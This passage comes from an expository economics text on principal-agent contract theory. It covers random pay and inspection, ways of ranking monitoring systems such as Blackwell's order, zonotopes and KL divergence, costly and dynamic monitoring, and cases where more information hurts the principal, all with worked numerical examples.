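With c = 0.25, the best maximum is about 0.618 and the guarantee is 0.382. Peng and Tang (2024) derive the same distribution in *Optimal Robust Contract Design* and extend it to teams of agents. The table gives the guarantees for other costs.

| Cost of the known action | Best fixed share | Guarantee | Highest random share | Guarantee | Ratio of guarantees |
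|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.047 | 4.7 |
| 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 16 |

The ratio grows without limit as the cost approaches 1, although both guarantees approach zero.

The random share has a better guarantee than the fixed share but can earn less. With c = 0.25, a fixed share of one half earns the principal 0.25 if the agent also has the costless action with output 0.5, and 0.5 if the agent can only take the known action or do nothing. The random share earns 0.382 in both cases. A principal who doubts that the agent has any hidden options would be better off with the fixed share.

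Randomising can benefit the agent as well. In an example from Kambhampati and colleagues, the principal knows of one action that produces 4 at a cost of 1 and another that produces 1.25 at no cost. Without randomising, she does best by offering a share close to zero, which guarantees her about 1.25. With a random share of up to 0.618, she guarantees herself 1.53, and the agent almost always gets a positive share.

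Random contracts can be limited to shares of output without weakening the principal's guarantee. For a single pay schedule, linear programming gives a straight line that lies on or above the schedule at every output. Paying along this line has at least as good a guarantee, and the principal can then drop the line's fixed payment, which saves money without affecting the agent's choices. Kambhampati and colleagues extend this argument to random contracts by replacing each schedule with a line, one at a time, while keeping the probabilities the same.

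They also construct a set of actions against which no contract earns more than the random share's guaranteed profit. Against this set, every share she might draw earns her the same profit. She therefore has no reason to draw again after seeing the result, and doesn't need to commit to the lottery. Letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts doesn't improve the guarantee either.

However, randomising helps only if the agent's actions are settled before the draw. Peng and Tang note that it has no value if the worst case can depend on the share drawn. An agent with time to find a shortcut suited to his share could reduce the principal's guarantee to that of a fixed share.

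If the principal observes several measures, the same argument leads to random contracts that are linear in her own payoff from them, so the agent's pay doesn't depend on measures that don't affect this payoff. An unknown action might let the agent produce any pattern of signals without effort, so the fast convergence of pass-fail contracts depends on a complete list of the agent's possible deviations.

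### Random checking

Choosing at random whom to inspect differs from paying at random, because an inspection is informative. Suppose the principal can inspect each agent once on average, and each inspection gives one normal signal of the kind in the earlier examples. She can inspect once every time, or toss a coin and inspect either twice or not at all. The KL divergence is 1/2 in both cases, but the coin toss raises the chi-squared divergence from 1.7 to 3.2, so the lower bound on the variance of the agent's utility falls by almost half.

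In *Monitoring in Multiagent Organizations*, Baldenius, Melumad and Ziv (2002) study a firm with two agents and one monitor, who can make two observations. The monitor can observe each agent once, or observe one randomly chosen agent twice. In the second case, the observed agent's pay is linear in the two results and the other agent gets a flat wage. Baldenius and colleagues prove that random checking costs the firm less than the best linear contract based on one observation of each agent.

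Suppose the bonus rate per observation is the same as under regular checking, and the agent is equally well off whether or not the monitor observes him. The risk premium is then the same as before. Now suppose the bonus rate is a little lower and the agent is slightly worse off when observed. He values extra money more when he is worse off, so he still has enough reason to work. The lower bonus rate reduces his risk from noise, and the small difference between being observed and not adds almost no risk. If effort, risk aversion and the variance of the noise all equal 1, the premium falls from 0.50 to 0.34 per agent. Observation then acts as a punishment that leaves him worse off by the equivalent of 0.74 in money.

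Baldenius and colleagues compare only contracts with linear pay, and leave open whether random checking would also beat the best nonlinear contract. Random checking can improve on a pass-fail contract when data are rich. For the agent with effort cost 0.8 and a wage floor of −6.9, the best pass-fail contract on sixteen signals has an agency cost of 0.0012. Suppose the principal instead tosses a coin to decide whether to collect 32 signals or none, and the agent learns the result only after he has acted. She pays the high wage unless she collects the signals and he fails the test. The agency cost drops to about 0.00015, because an agent who works almost never fails a test on 32 signals.

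The penalty has to be larger, since a shirker now escapes inspection half the time. With the coin toss, failing an inspection must lower the agent's utility by about 1.8, which takes his wage down to the floor. If the principal inspected him only a quarter of the time, the penalty would have to be at least 3.2, however much data each inspection produced, and the wage floor rules that out.

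## Choosing between monitoring systems

A principal often has to choose a monitoring system before she knows much about the agents who will work under it. A factory might buy one scanner and use it for hundreds of workers who differ in how much they dislike risk and effort. The principal would therefore like a rule that compares systems by their signal probabilities alone. The most demanding rules hold for almost any agent but leave most pairs of systems unranked, while rules that rank nearly every pair do so for only one kind of problem.

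### Adding a signal

Suppose the principal already bases pay on a signal x and could also record a signal y at no cost. Holmstrom proved that y is worth having unless the joint probability of the two signals has the form

p(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a).

If a signal x is a sufficient statistic for the agent's action, then once the principal knows x, the distribution of a second signal y is the same whatever the agent did. Basing pay on y as well would be no better than basing it on a coin toss. This result is called the informativeness principle.

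If the condition fails, then for some value of x, one group of y values is better evidence of effort than the rest. The principal can raise pay slightly when y falls in that group and lower it slightly otherwise, keeping average pay the same. Pay changes of size ε add a risk premium of order ε² but strengthen incentives by an amount of order ε. For small enough ε, the gain from stronger incentives exceeds the added risk premium, however noisy y is.

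Holmstrom's repairman example shows the size of the gain from richer monitoring. The repairman's effort, a, is the expected life of the part he maintains. Suppose the machine stops when either that part or a second part he can't control fails. The principal wants effort of 1/2, and the second part also lasts 1/2 on average. In this model, the agency cost is a² divided by the Fisher information in the signals. Recording which part failed, as well as the running time, doubles the information, so the agency cost falls from 0.25 to 0.125. For the same running time, the repairman is paid more if the second part failed than if his own did.

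The principle also applies if the principal looks up y only after a bad result, or only at random, which may save most of the expense of collecting it. But the principle doesn't measure how much y is worth, and Holmstrom warns that it can fail if the principal uses only simple contracts. For example, suppose the agent's effort cost is 0.8 and the principal has two independent verdicts, one right 90% of the time and the other right 51% of the time. If she can use only two wages, she does best to ignore the second verdict. Failing the agent only when both verdicts are bad would raise the agency cost from 4.5 to 5.0.

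### Garbled signals

The informativeness principle only covers comparisons between a system and the same system with extra information. The principal needs a broader rule to compare two separate scanners. Holmstrom believed that, in general, only the rule David Blackwell introduced in 1951 would work.

System A is better than system B in Blackwell's order if someone who sees only A's signal could reproduce B's by adding noise or merging signals, without knowing the action. B is then called a garbling of A. Grossman and Hart showed in 1983 that A never costs the principal more than B if the agent's utility from money is separable from his disutility of effort. She could use A's signal to generate a fake B signal and pay the wage specified by the best contract under B, which would give the agent the same incentives as under B. She could then replace any remaining lottery with a sure wage that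 costs no more.

To apply this rule, the principal has to know the signal probabilities after every action, but the only thing they need to know about the agent is that the agent's utility is separable. However, the rule cannot rank most pairs of systems, because neither system is a garbling of the other.

*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* gives an example with three performance measures. A project ends "left" or "right". A worker chooses the probability a of "right" at a cost of a², and the firm wants a = 1. It can't see the result, and wages can't be negative. To get a = 1, it has to make his average utility from pay at least 2 higher after "right" than after "left". The measures are:

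- Steady: always gives a reading, which is correct 70% of the time.
- Patchy: gives no reading half the time, and otherwise a reading that is correct 80% of the time.
- Graded: gives a strong reading half the time, correct 80% of the time, and otherwise a weak one, correct 60% of the time.

The graded system ranks above the other two in Blackwell's order. Ignoring the difference between strong and weak readings turns it into the steady system, and discarding the weak readings turns it into the patchy system. Blackwell's order doesn't rank the steady and patchy systems against each other, because neither is a garbling of the other. The table gives the lowest average wage for two kinds of worker.

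| Measure | Risk-neutral worker | Worker with utility √w |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3.50 | 17.5 |
| Patchy | 2.67 | 17.8 |
| Graded | 2.67 | 15.5 |

The risk-neutral worker is cheaper to motivate under the patchy measure, but the risk-averse worker is cheaper to motivate under the steady one. No ranking of the two measures could therefore hold for every agent, so Blackwell's order correctly leaves them unranked.

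### Comparing pass-fail tests

Blackwell designed his order for all decisions, including those with many options. A principal's problem is simpler because after each signal she chooses only the agent's pay, which is a single number. She can therefore compare monitoring systems using a less demanding order, based on a geometric object called a zonotope.

If a contract's utilities v(x) lie between 0 and 1, v(x) can be read as the chance that the agent passes a test after signal x. Each test has a list of pass probabilities, one for each true outcome. A monitoring system's zonotope is the set of all such lists it can produce. System A is better than system B in the zonotope order if A can produce every list that B can.

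In the example, a test under steady that passes the worker when the reading is "right" passes him 30% of the time after "left" and 70% of the time after "right". Under patchy, a test that passes him 30% of the time after "left" can pass him at most 60% of the time after "right". But if the test must pass him 10% of the time after "left", it can pass him up to 40% of the time after "right" under patchy and only 23% under steady. Neither system's zonotope therefore contains the other's, and graded's contains both.

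*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* proves that A costs no more than B in every problem with separable utility if and only if A is better in this order. The result holds for all actions, effort costs and attitudes to monetary risk, with or without limits on pay. The order also ranks the principal's profits if she can choose the target.

The proof assigns each true outcome a weight representing how much the principal gains from giving the agent more utility after that outcome. For each signal, these weights combine into one number z, and the principal chooses the wage t that maximises z × u(t) − t. The maximum is a convex function of z, so its average rises when z becomes more spread out. One system's zonotope contains another's exactly when z is more spread out under the first system for every set of weights.

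Chen (2025), in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, derives the same ranking from this condition on spreads. The comparison does not require the first-order approach, a common shortcut that checks only whether the agent would gain from a small change in effort.

The zonotope order is the same as Blackwell's when there are two outcomes, and can rank more pairs only when there are at least three. Suppose a project has three possible results, equally likely under the target action. One measure reveals the result half the time and is blank otherwise. The other always rules out one of the two results that didn't happen, chosen at random. The second measure is not a garbling of the first, because someone who only has to name a result that didn't happen can always succeed with the second measure but not with the first.

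For writing contracts, though, the revealing measure is at least as good in every problem. Suppose the principal wants to give an agent with utility √w an average utility of 1 after the first result and 1/2 after each of the others. With the measure that rules out results, she pays him 1 unless it rules out the first result, at an average cost of 0.67. With the revealing measure, she gives him utility 4/3 when it shows the first result, 1/3 when it shows another and 2/3 when it is blank, at an average cost of 0.56.

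### Spreading out the likelihood ratio

The zonotope order has to hold for every target and every set of possible actions. If the principal already knows the target, a weaker condition is enough. Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, compares only the distributions of the likelihood ratio. One system is better than another if its ratio has the same mean but is more spread out (a mean-preserving spread). Kim found that this condition ranks more pairs of systems than either Holmstrom's principle or Blackwell's order.

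Suppose a worker chooses effort a between 0 and 1, and the principal wants effort 1/2. The worker passes one test with probability a and another with probability 1/8 + a − a²/2. At the target, he passes either test half the time. From there, a small increase in effort raises his chance of passing the first test twice as much, so the likelihood ratio is more spread out under the first test and Kim's criterion favours it. To induce the target effort with the second test, the principal needs twice the gap in utility between a pass and a fail, which makes the variance of utility four times as large. Blackwell's order doesn't rank the two tests, because any garbling of the first has a pass probability that is linear in a, whereas the second test's is quadratic.

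This comparison is valid only if deterring small changes in effort is enough. Suppose a third test also passes the worker half the time at effort 1/2, and responds to small changes there three times as strongly as the first test. Kim's criterion would then rank it highest. But if it also passes half of the workers who make no effort, no bonus for passing can make a worker prefer effort 1/2 to no effort.

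When the agent has only a few actions, the principal can avoid this problem by comparing the ratio R(x) = p(x | a) / p(x | a*) for each deviation a that costs the agent less than the target action a*. As Frick and colleagues explain, Kim and Ian Jewitt (2007) showed that she needs this kind of comparison if she sees one signal and wants a ranking that holds for any agent preferences.

Any mean-preserving spread of R also raises the measures used earlier to calculate costs, because each is the average of a convex function of R under the target. The chi-squared divergence averages (R − 1)², and KL(a, a*) averages R ln R. But a higher chi-squared or KL divergence doesn't imply a mean-preserving spread, so the order still leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

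*Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* finds that two auditing policies are rarely comparable in this way. It proposes also comparing them by third-order dominance, which accounts for skewness. This criterion can often rank the policies if the third derivative of the inverse of the agent's utility function always has the same sign.

For example, suppose two inspection systems each flag 10% of agents who work. The first flags 19% of shirkers, so a flag is evidence of shirking, while the second flags only 1% of shirkers, so a flag is evidence of work. Both systems need the same gap in utility and produce the same variance, and neither likelihood ratio is a mean-preserving spread of the other. But the first system's ratio is skewed towards high values, because flags are rare and each one is evidence of shirking.

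Suppose an agent has effort cost 0.05 and the same utility of money as before. His h has a positive third derivative, so it is less curved at low utilities than at high ones. A rare punishment therefore costs the principal less than a rare reward with the same variance. The agency cost is 0.12 with the first system and 0.24 with the second.

### Risk-neutral agents

If the agent is risk-neutral and wages can't be negative, only the most extreme signals matter. The principal need not consider how often they occur, because spreading pay over more signals gives the agent no valuable insurance. The conic-span order compares systems for this class of problems. It uses contracts whose utilities are non-negative but have no upper limit, and ranks A above B if A can produce every list of average utilities that B can. (The column-space order removes the lower limit too, and ranks systems only by which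 actions they can implement.)

In the project example, a reading of "right" is more likely when the worker chooses "right" than when he chooses "left", by a factor of 2.33 under steady and four under patchy. The firm pays a risk-neutral worker only after a reading of "right", so the higher ratio reduces the cost from 3.50 under steady to 2.67 under patchy. Graded's strong readings also have a ratio of four, so it does no better than patchy for such a worker. Its weak readings save money only if the worker is risk-averse, in which case the firm also pays him something after a weak reading of "right".

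The conic-span order ranks every pair of systems that the zonotope order ranks, as well as some other pairs, but it is valid for a much smaller class of agents. A principal who bought patchy on this basis and then hired the worker with utility √w would pay slightly more than with steady.

### When data are rich

When the principal has many independent signals about one action, she can compare monitoring systems by the smallest value of KL(a, a*) across all deviations a that cost the agent less than the target action a*. The convergence theorem implies that the system with the larger minimum lets her implement the target at lower cost once the number of signals, n, is large enough. Frick and colleagues add that a pass-fail contract under that system then costs less than any contract under the other.

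This ranks almost every pair of systems. The principal needs to know the signal distributions and which actions cost the agent less than the target action, but not how much less they cost or how risk-averse the agent is. The result requires that she can hold the agent to his outside option.

Frick and colleagues illustrate the ranking with two scanners whose two error rates are swapped. The first, from the earlier examples, gives a bad scan 1% of the time after careful work and 80% after careless work. A bad scan is 80 times as likely if the worker was careless, so this scanner gives precise bad news. The second gives precise good news, because it gives a clean scan 80% of the time after careful work and 1% after careless work.

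When data are rich, the scanner that gives precise bad news is better than the one that gives precise good news, because its KL(careless, careful) is higher (3.2 versus 1.5). The principal mainly wants to avoid failing a careful worker. With precise bad news, a careful worker hardly ever produces a run of bad scans that looks like careless work. With precise good news, such runs are more likely because one in five of his scans is bad.

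For the agent with effort cost 0.8, the advantage of precise bad news appears well before n is large. With one scan, the agency cost is about 0.34 under precise bad news. Under precise good news, the principal can't get effort from him, because a pass would have to give him utility above 1, which no wage can do. With three scans, the best pass-fail contract costs 0.00006 more than the first best under precise bad news and 0.20 more under precise good news.

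The minimum matters when the agent has several deviations. Suppose the principal wants high effort from the widget worker, for whom low, middle and high effort cost 0, 0.6 and 1. The original check passes with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at these three levels, and a new check passes with probability 0.4, 0.45 and 0.8. The new check is much worse at exposing low effort, with a KL divergence of 0.38 instead of 0.83. But it is better at exposing middle effort, which is the harder deviation to detect with either check, so the minimum rises from 0.22 to 0.30. With enough checks, the new system will therefore cost less.

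When the number of checks is moderate, the original check may be the better choice. Suppose there are twenty checks and the worker fails if nine or fewer pass. With high effort, he fails 0.06% of the time with either check. The gap in utility between passing and failing has to be 1.32 with the new check and 1.00 with the original, because low effort saves him the most and he is less likely to fail for it with the new check. The original check therefore exposes him to less risk under this test.

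### How the problem changes the ranking

The ranking of the two scanners reverses if the worker is risk-neutral and wages can't be negative. With one scan, the earlier rent formula gives him a rent of about 0.25 times the difference in effort cost under precise bad news, but only 0.013 times that difference under precise good news.

More scans do not restore the KL ranking for this worker. With n scans, the principal pays him only if all of them are clean. Careful work makes that outcome 4.95ⁿ times as likely as careless work does under precise bad news, and 80ⁿ times as likely under precise good news, so precise good news gives the lower rent for every n. However, with ten scans under precise good news, a careful worker gets paid only 11% of the time, which would make the contract very costly if he were risk-averse.

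The scanners rank equally if the worker is risk-averse, faces a binding wage floor and has only two actions. The rate of convergence is then the Chernoff distance, which is symmetric in the two actions.

| Problem | Measure | Precise bad news | Precise good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse agent, low floor, many signals | KL(careless, careful) | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Risk-averse agent, binding floor, many signals | Chernoff distance | 0.66 | 0.66 |
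| Risk-neutral agent, floor of zero, one signal | Rent as a share of the effort-cost difference | 0.25 | 0.013 |

A higher number is better in the first two rows and a lower one in the last.

The scanners also tie for someone who only wants to learn what the worker did. Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith (2002) derived an index of how fast a decision-maker learns from many independent signals, which with two possible states ranks systems by their Chernoff distance. An inspector who doesn't know whether the work was careful has to worry about both kinds of mistake, and the scanners tie on this measure because they are mirror images of each other. The principal in the contracting problem already knows what the worker will choose, so she has much less reason to care about mistakes in the worker's favour. A firm that picks a monitoring system for how accurately it identifies bad work may therefore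 pick the wrong one for setting pay.

No amount of data makes either scanner better for every purpose. In *Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) show that, with two states and apart from exceptional cases, many draws from one system are better in Blackwell's order than the same number from another exactly when the first has higher Rényi divergences. These measures include the KL divergence and, at one extreme, the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. Precise bad news has the higher KL(careless, careful), but precise good news has the higher logarithm of the largest careful-to-careless ratio, 4.4 against 1.6. So Blackwell's order never ranks the two, while the KL ranking can, because it covers only one kind of problem.

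### Who gains from better monitoring

These rules all rank monitoring systems by what is best for the principal. The agent earns no rent under any system that lets her hold him to his outside option, so he is equally well off under all such systems. If a wage floor binds, he may prefer a system that the rules rank lower.

*Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) calculates how far the choice of monitoring system alone can shift the gains between principal and worker. Suppose a risk-neutral worker can either work, which costs him 0.8 and is worth 2 to the principal, or idle, which costs him nothing and is worth nothing. Wages can't be negative. The system always passes him if he works, and passes him with probability p if he idles. To get him to work, the principal has to pay him at least 0.8/(1 − p) after a pass.

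If idlers never pass, the employer pays 0.8 and keeps the whole gain of 1.2. If half of them pass, she pays 1.6, and if 60% pass, she pays 2 and the worker gets the whole gain. He works in every case, so total welfare is always 1.2. Babichenko and colleagues prove that a suitable system with only two signals can produce any division between these extremes. A union that negotiates over monitoring would therefore want the least accurate system under which the employer still pays for effort.

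## Deciding how much data to buy and what to leave out

So far the principal has received her signals for free. In practice monitoring costs money, and a principal who pays for data can choose when to stop collecting them, how finely to grade them and what not to record. These choices affect the form of the best contract. In some settings, extra information makes the principal worse off even if it is free.

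### Paying to watch

In Georgiadis and Szentes's model, the agent chooses his effort a once. The principal then watches a noisy path that rises at an average rate of a, which is like observing a stream of tiny, normally distributed signals. She pays a fixed price per unit of time and can decide when to stop based on what she has seen so far.

If the principal stops watching at time t with the path at X, the score is s = X − a*t. Nothing else about the path matters for deterring small cuts in effort. She can produce any distribution of scores with mean zero and finite variance at an average cost equal to the variance, because the variance of the score grows by 1 per unit of watching time and results on Skorokhod embedding supply the stopping rule. The rare-bonus contract described earlier relied on this. She can therefore choose a distribution of scores instead of a stopping rule.

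Georgiadis and Szentes solve this problem as a zero-sum game. An imaginary opponent, Nature, sets a price λ on incentives, and the principal chooses wages and a distribution of scores to minimise the average of

w(s) + s² − λ[s × u(w(s)) − c′(a*)].

Nature chooses λ to make the same average as large as possible. Once λ is fixed, the incentive constraint drops out and the principal can choose the best wage for each score separately. Let Z(s) be the cost at score s with that wage. Z curves upward at negative scores, where the wage is at the floor. If λ is large enough, Z curves downward over a range of positive scores, where bonuses are a cheap source of incentives, and upward again once s² dominates.

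A straight line under the curve touches it at one negative and one positive score. Because scores average zero, no distribution can have an average cost below the line's height at zero. A distribution with only those two scores has exactly that average cost, so it is the principal's best reply. Nature's best reply is the λ at which the incentive constraint holds with equality. Georgiadis and Szentes prove that exactly one pair of choices satisfies both conditions, and this pair solves the original problem.

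The principal keeps monitoring while the score is between two thresholds and stops when it reaches either one. She pays the floor wage at the lower threshold and adds a bonus at the upper one. This pass-fail contract is exactly optimal, whereas it would be only close to optimal with a fixed number of signals.

The theorem requires the curvature of h to rise without limit as utility rises. This holds for constant absolute risk aversion, log utility, and constant relative risk aversion with γ above 1/2. (Below 1/2, rare bonuses get arbitrarily close to the first best, at least if only small cuts in effort matter.) For other utility functions, if the game has an equilibrium, some best contract uses two or three wages.

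Suppose the agent's utility of money is the cube root of his wage, so γ is 2/3. The wage floor is 0, watching costs 1 per unit of time, and effort has a marginal cost of 1 at the target effort of 1. (Georgiadis and Szentes assume that marginal utility is finite at the floor, which fails here, but the argument still works.) If the principal stops watching when the score reaches −ℓ or H, it ends at H with probability ℓ/(ℓ + H), the average watching time is ℓH, and the bonus must give the agent 1/ℓ + 1/H in utility. Her cheapest thresholds are about −0.78 and 2.35. A quarter of the time, she pays a bonus of 4.9, and her average total cost is 3.07, including 1.84 for watching.

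If the principal had to fix the watching time in advance, the final score would be normally distributed and could take any value. Each higher score would be slightly stronger evidence of effort, so the best schedule would pay nothing for negative scores and a different wage for each positive one. The best fixed time is 2.31, and the total cost rises to 3.85 because she sometimes pays to watch after the score is decisive and sometimes has to stop while it is still unclear.

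With a floor of 0 and γ between 1/2 and 1, the chance of a bonus is 1 − 1/(2γ). It is 9% for γ = 0.55 and 44% for γ = 0.9, so more risk-averse agents get smaller, more frequent bonuses. In the example, if the price of monitoring doubles, the principal monitors 24% less and raises the bonus by 52%. If the marginal cost of effort doubles, both the monitoring time and the bonus rise by a factor of 2.3. Monitoring and bonuses are therefore complements when the principal wants more effort, but she substitutes bonuses for monitoring when data become expensive. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) gives a related example with normal signals, in which the principal buys precision and induces effort, and the joint cost of the two determines whether producing information is worthwhile.

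The contract deters small cuts in effort, but the principal still has to check that it deters large ones. An agent who does nothing gets the bonus 0.7% of the time, which lowers his average utility from pay by 0.41. If effort a costs him a³/3, doing nothing saves him 0.33, so the contract works. If effort costs a²/2, which has the same marginal cost at the target, doing nothing saves him 0.5, so he makes no effort. Georgiadis and Szentes prove that the contract works if the marginal cost of effort rises steeply enough.

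A principal often has some free data, such as a company's published profits, before she buys any. Georgiadis and Szentes show that she should buy more only if the score from the free data falls inside a certain interval. Outside it, she should base the agent's pay on the free data alone.

### Grading the data

Sometimes a firm already has the data but must pay to process them. A call centre may record every conversation and use speech-analytics software to turn the recordings into ratings such as "satisfactory". In *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, the principal sorts raw data into a limited number of grades and attaches a wage to each. The processing cost depends only on how likely each grade is, and rises whenever she splits a grade in two. One such cost is entropy, which is roughly the average number of binary digits needed to report a grade.

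With one agent and two effort levels, the best grades are intervals of the likelihood ratio R, which is high for signals that suggest shirking. To see why, suppose a call with a high R is in a better-paid grade than a call with a low R. The principal can swap equal probabilities of such calls between the two grades. When the agent works, each grade is as likely as before, so the processing cost and the average wage don't change. But the agent has a stronger incentive to work, so the principal can spend less on wages.

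In the paper's example, the agent gets utility √w from a wage w, effort lowers his utility by c, wages can't be negative, and 1 − R is uniformly distributed between −1/2 and 1/2 if he works. The best system with two grades pays 81c² for the top third of calls and nothing for the rest, so the average wage is 27c². The average wage falls to 25c² with three grades and 24.5c² with four, but it never falls below 24c², however many grades there are. The principal should add a third grade only if the extra processing costs less than 2c², and a fourth only if that costs less than a further 0.5c².

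With several agents, the principal can grade each one separately or the group as a whole. The paper finds she should switch to group grades as processing gets more expensive. If one agent has several tasks, she should spend more on assessing the tasks he is more tempted to neglect.

The raw data can also come from colleagues, whose own work teaches them things that help them judge each other's. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) look for contracts under which the only possible outcome among rational agents is that everyone works. The best contract gives the agents whom the principal can most easily monitor herself more authority to evaluate others. Giving agents more diverse tasks makes their information more valuable but weakens peer monitoring, so the principal skews public assignments towards her own core expertise. She can reduce this distortion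 by assigning tasks randomly and confidentially.

### Monitoring that leads to dismissal

In a long job, the principal can change her monitoring over time. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2023) studies a worker on a fixed wage who decides at every moment whether to work. The principal can motivate him only with the prospect of keeping his job. She commits to a plan for which signals to buy and when to dismiss him, and more precise signals cost more. In the leading example, a signal's cost is the KL divergence between its distributions when he works and when he shirks.

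If the employer needs effort throughout, her best plan is to look for rare bad news and dismiss the worker as soon as it arrives. Wong stresses that this news is inconclusive, so a worker who never shirked can still lose his job.

Suppose shirking gains the worker 1 a month, and the principal dismisses him when bad news arrives, which costs him 10. If bad news is L times as likely when he shirks, it must arrive at a rate of at least 0.1/(L − 1) a month even when he works, or he will shirk. At that minimum rate, with L = 2, the principal would dismiss a worker who never shirks after 10 months on average. With L = 11, she would dismiss him after 100 months on average, but under the KL cost she would spend about 2.5 times as much on monitoring.

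The principal could instead collect many weak signals and adjust the worker's prospects a little after each one. But the worker learns where he stands from every adjustment and can use this to choose when to shirk, so the principal has to deter shirking after each possible history. Wong calls this problem information exposure. The principal reduces it by combining weak signals into one strong enough to justify dismissal. A worker who still has his job then knows only how long he has held it.

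Over time the bad news becomes more precise and less frequent. The job becomes more valuable to the worker, so the threat of losing it motivates him more. The frequency of bad news falls so fast that he has a positive chance of never losing his job.

Patience brings the parties closer to the efficient outcome in models with fixed monitoring, but not in Wong's model, where the principal uses it to save on monitoring instead of accumulating more evidence. If both parties become twice as patient, her best plan runs at half the speed and their payoffs stay the same.

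If the principal can also let the worker shirk, permanent permission to shirk serves as a reward, which Wong compares to tenure. The best plan starts with a trial period of fixed length, during which she looks either for bad news that leads to dismissal or for good news that leads to tenure. If no such news has arrived by the end, in some plans she decides immediately between dismissal and tenure, and in others she keeps monitoring, with both kinds of news arriving at constant rates.

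The best kind of news depends on what the principal can adjust. In *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring* (Dai, Wang and Yang, 2019), she divides a limited monitoring capacity between evidence that the agent worked and evidence that he didn't. She looks only for evidence that he worked when his stake in the relationship is low, and mainly for evidence that he didn't once his stake passes a threshold. Wong explains that his own result differs because conclusive bad news that can arrive only at a fixed rate is too rare to motivate an agent with little to lose, whereas the principal in his model can make bad news more frequent by accepting less precision.

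Monitoring doesn't always become less frequent. In *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026), the agent's hidden circumstances keep changing, and he adjusts his infractions to the monitoring he expects. What the principal learns goes out of date, so she has to keep learning.

Tests can also be too strong to teach the principal anything. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study a principal who wants to hire good agents and fire bad ones, and can't commit to future tests. A bad agent can imitate a good one at a cost of c per unit of time. Let H be his payoff from being hired, F his payoff from being fired and V the value to him of staying on probation. If good agents pass at rate λG and bad agents who don't imitate fail at rate λB, he refrains from imitating only if

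λG(H − V) + λB(V − F) ≤ c.

A stronger test would make him imitate the other type, so both types would produce the same results. This limits how informative the test can be. Fail signals count little toward the limit when V is close to F, and pass signals count little when V is close to H. Cetemen and Dilmé find that the principal looks for only one kind of result at a time, except at beliefs that stay the same when no news arrives. If she could commit, she would keep the same test throughout probation, even when almost certain of the agent's type.

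### When only the monitor sees the signal

Holmstrom's informativeness principle implies that a principal can never lose from a free extra signal, because she can write a contract that ignores it. This result relies on a court being able to verify the signals, and may fail if only the principal sees them, as when a manager forms a private opinion of someone's work.

*Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?* (Zhu, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of power a signal can have. Incentive power is how much shirking raises the chance of a bad result, which determines how large a punishment the principal needs. Statistical power is the chance that an agent who works avoids a bad result.

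Suppose effort costs 0.8 and the principal can only punish. One test gives a bad result 1% of the time if the agent works and 21% if he shirks. The punishment must be 4 to deter shirking, and an agent who works loses 0.04 on average. A second test gives a bad result 40% of the time if he works and 70% if he shirks. It has more incentive power, so a punishment of 2.67 is enough, but it has so little statistical power that an agent who works loses 1.07 on average, which is more than the effort costs him.

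A principal with both tests would like to promise to rely mainly on the first, but when monitoring is private, nobody can check whether she does. So, as with Lang's random pay, the contract has to leave her equally well off whichever result she reports. Zhu assumes that she then uses the reporting rule that gets the most effort out of the agent, which means failing him after any signal that effort makes even slightly less likely.

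Suppose the principal has an alarm that goes off with probability (1 − a) × 1% in each short period, where a is the agent's effort. She then adds a meter that steps down with probability 50% − a × 5%. The meter responds five times as strongly to effort, so she won't ignore it. She fails the agent whenever the alarm goes off or the meter steps down, which happens in about half of all periods however hard he works. The agent foresees this and insists on a contract in which failing has mild consequences. Zhu proves that as the periods become very short, the best contract with both signals pays him a flat wage. He then makes no effort, although the alarm alone could have motivated him.

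Zhu's remedy is to sample less often, for example by measuring total output once a month. Recording output every minute but looking at the record once a month doesn't help, because the principal would still have the detailed data and could punish the agent for any small dip.

The result depends on the reporting rule the principal is assumed to follow. Zhu (2024), in *Better monitoring … Worse outcome?*, notes that better information never hurts in earlier models of private monitoring, which allow a wider set of equilibria, but argues that many of those equilibria require an implausible kind of commitment. The assumed rule seems most realistic for a manager who can use new data at her own discretion, and Zhu presents the result as a warning about such data. If the problem is only that the principal might lie, she can sometimes restore her credibility by destroying value. *On The (Relative)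 Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting* (Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort, 2026) studies this remedy for a buyer who privately learns something about a seller's costs.

### Knowing too much to carry out a threat

The standard result also assumes that the principal sticks to the contract. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) drops this assumption and lets the two sides renegotiate. Cheaper information can then weaken incentives by making it harder for the principal to commit to threats.

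Suppose that under a contract, a worker keeps his job if his project succeeds and is dismissed if it fails. The project fails with probability 10% if he works and 50% if he shirks. Dismissal would lower his payoff by 2.5, and effort lowers it by 0.8. Shirking raises his expected loss from dismissal by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, which is more than the 0.8 he would save, so he works. The principal knows nothing about his talent and expects a replacement to be just as good, so she is willing to dismiss him if the project fails.

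Now suppose the principal also learns whether the worker is talented, and half of all workers are. After a failure, she and a talented worker would both rather cancel the dismissal. If the worker doesn't know his own talent when he chooses his effort, shirking raises his expected loss by only 0.5, so he shirks, and the principal would do better not to learn whether he is talented.

Renegotiation is not always harmful, since it leaves the agent's incentives unchanged in Hermalin and Katz's model. Crémer's problem arises when the new deal is better for the agent than the punishment he was supposed to fear. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer 2009) shows that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what he knows, even without hidden action.

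### Agents who conform

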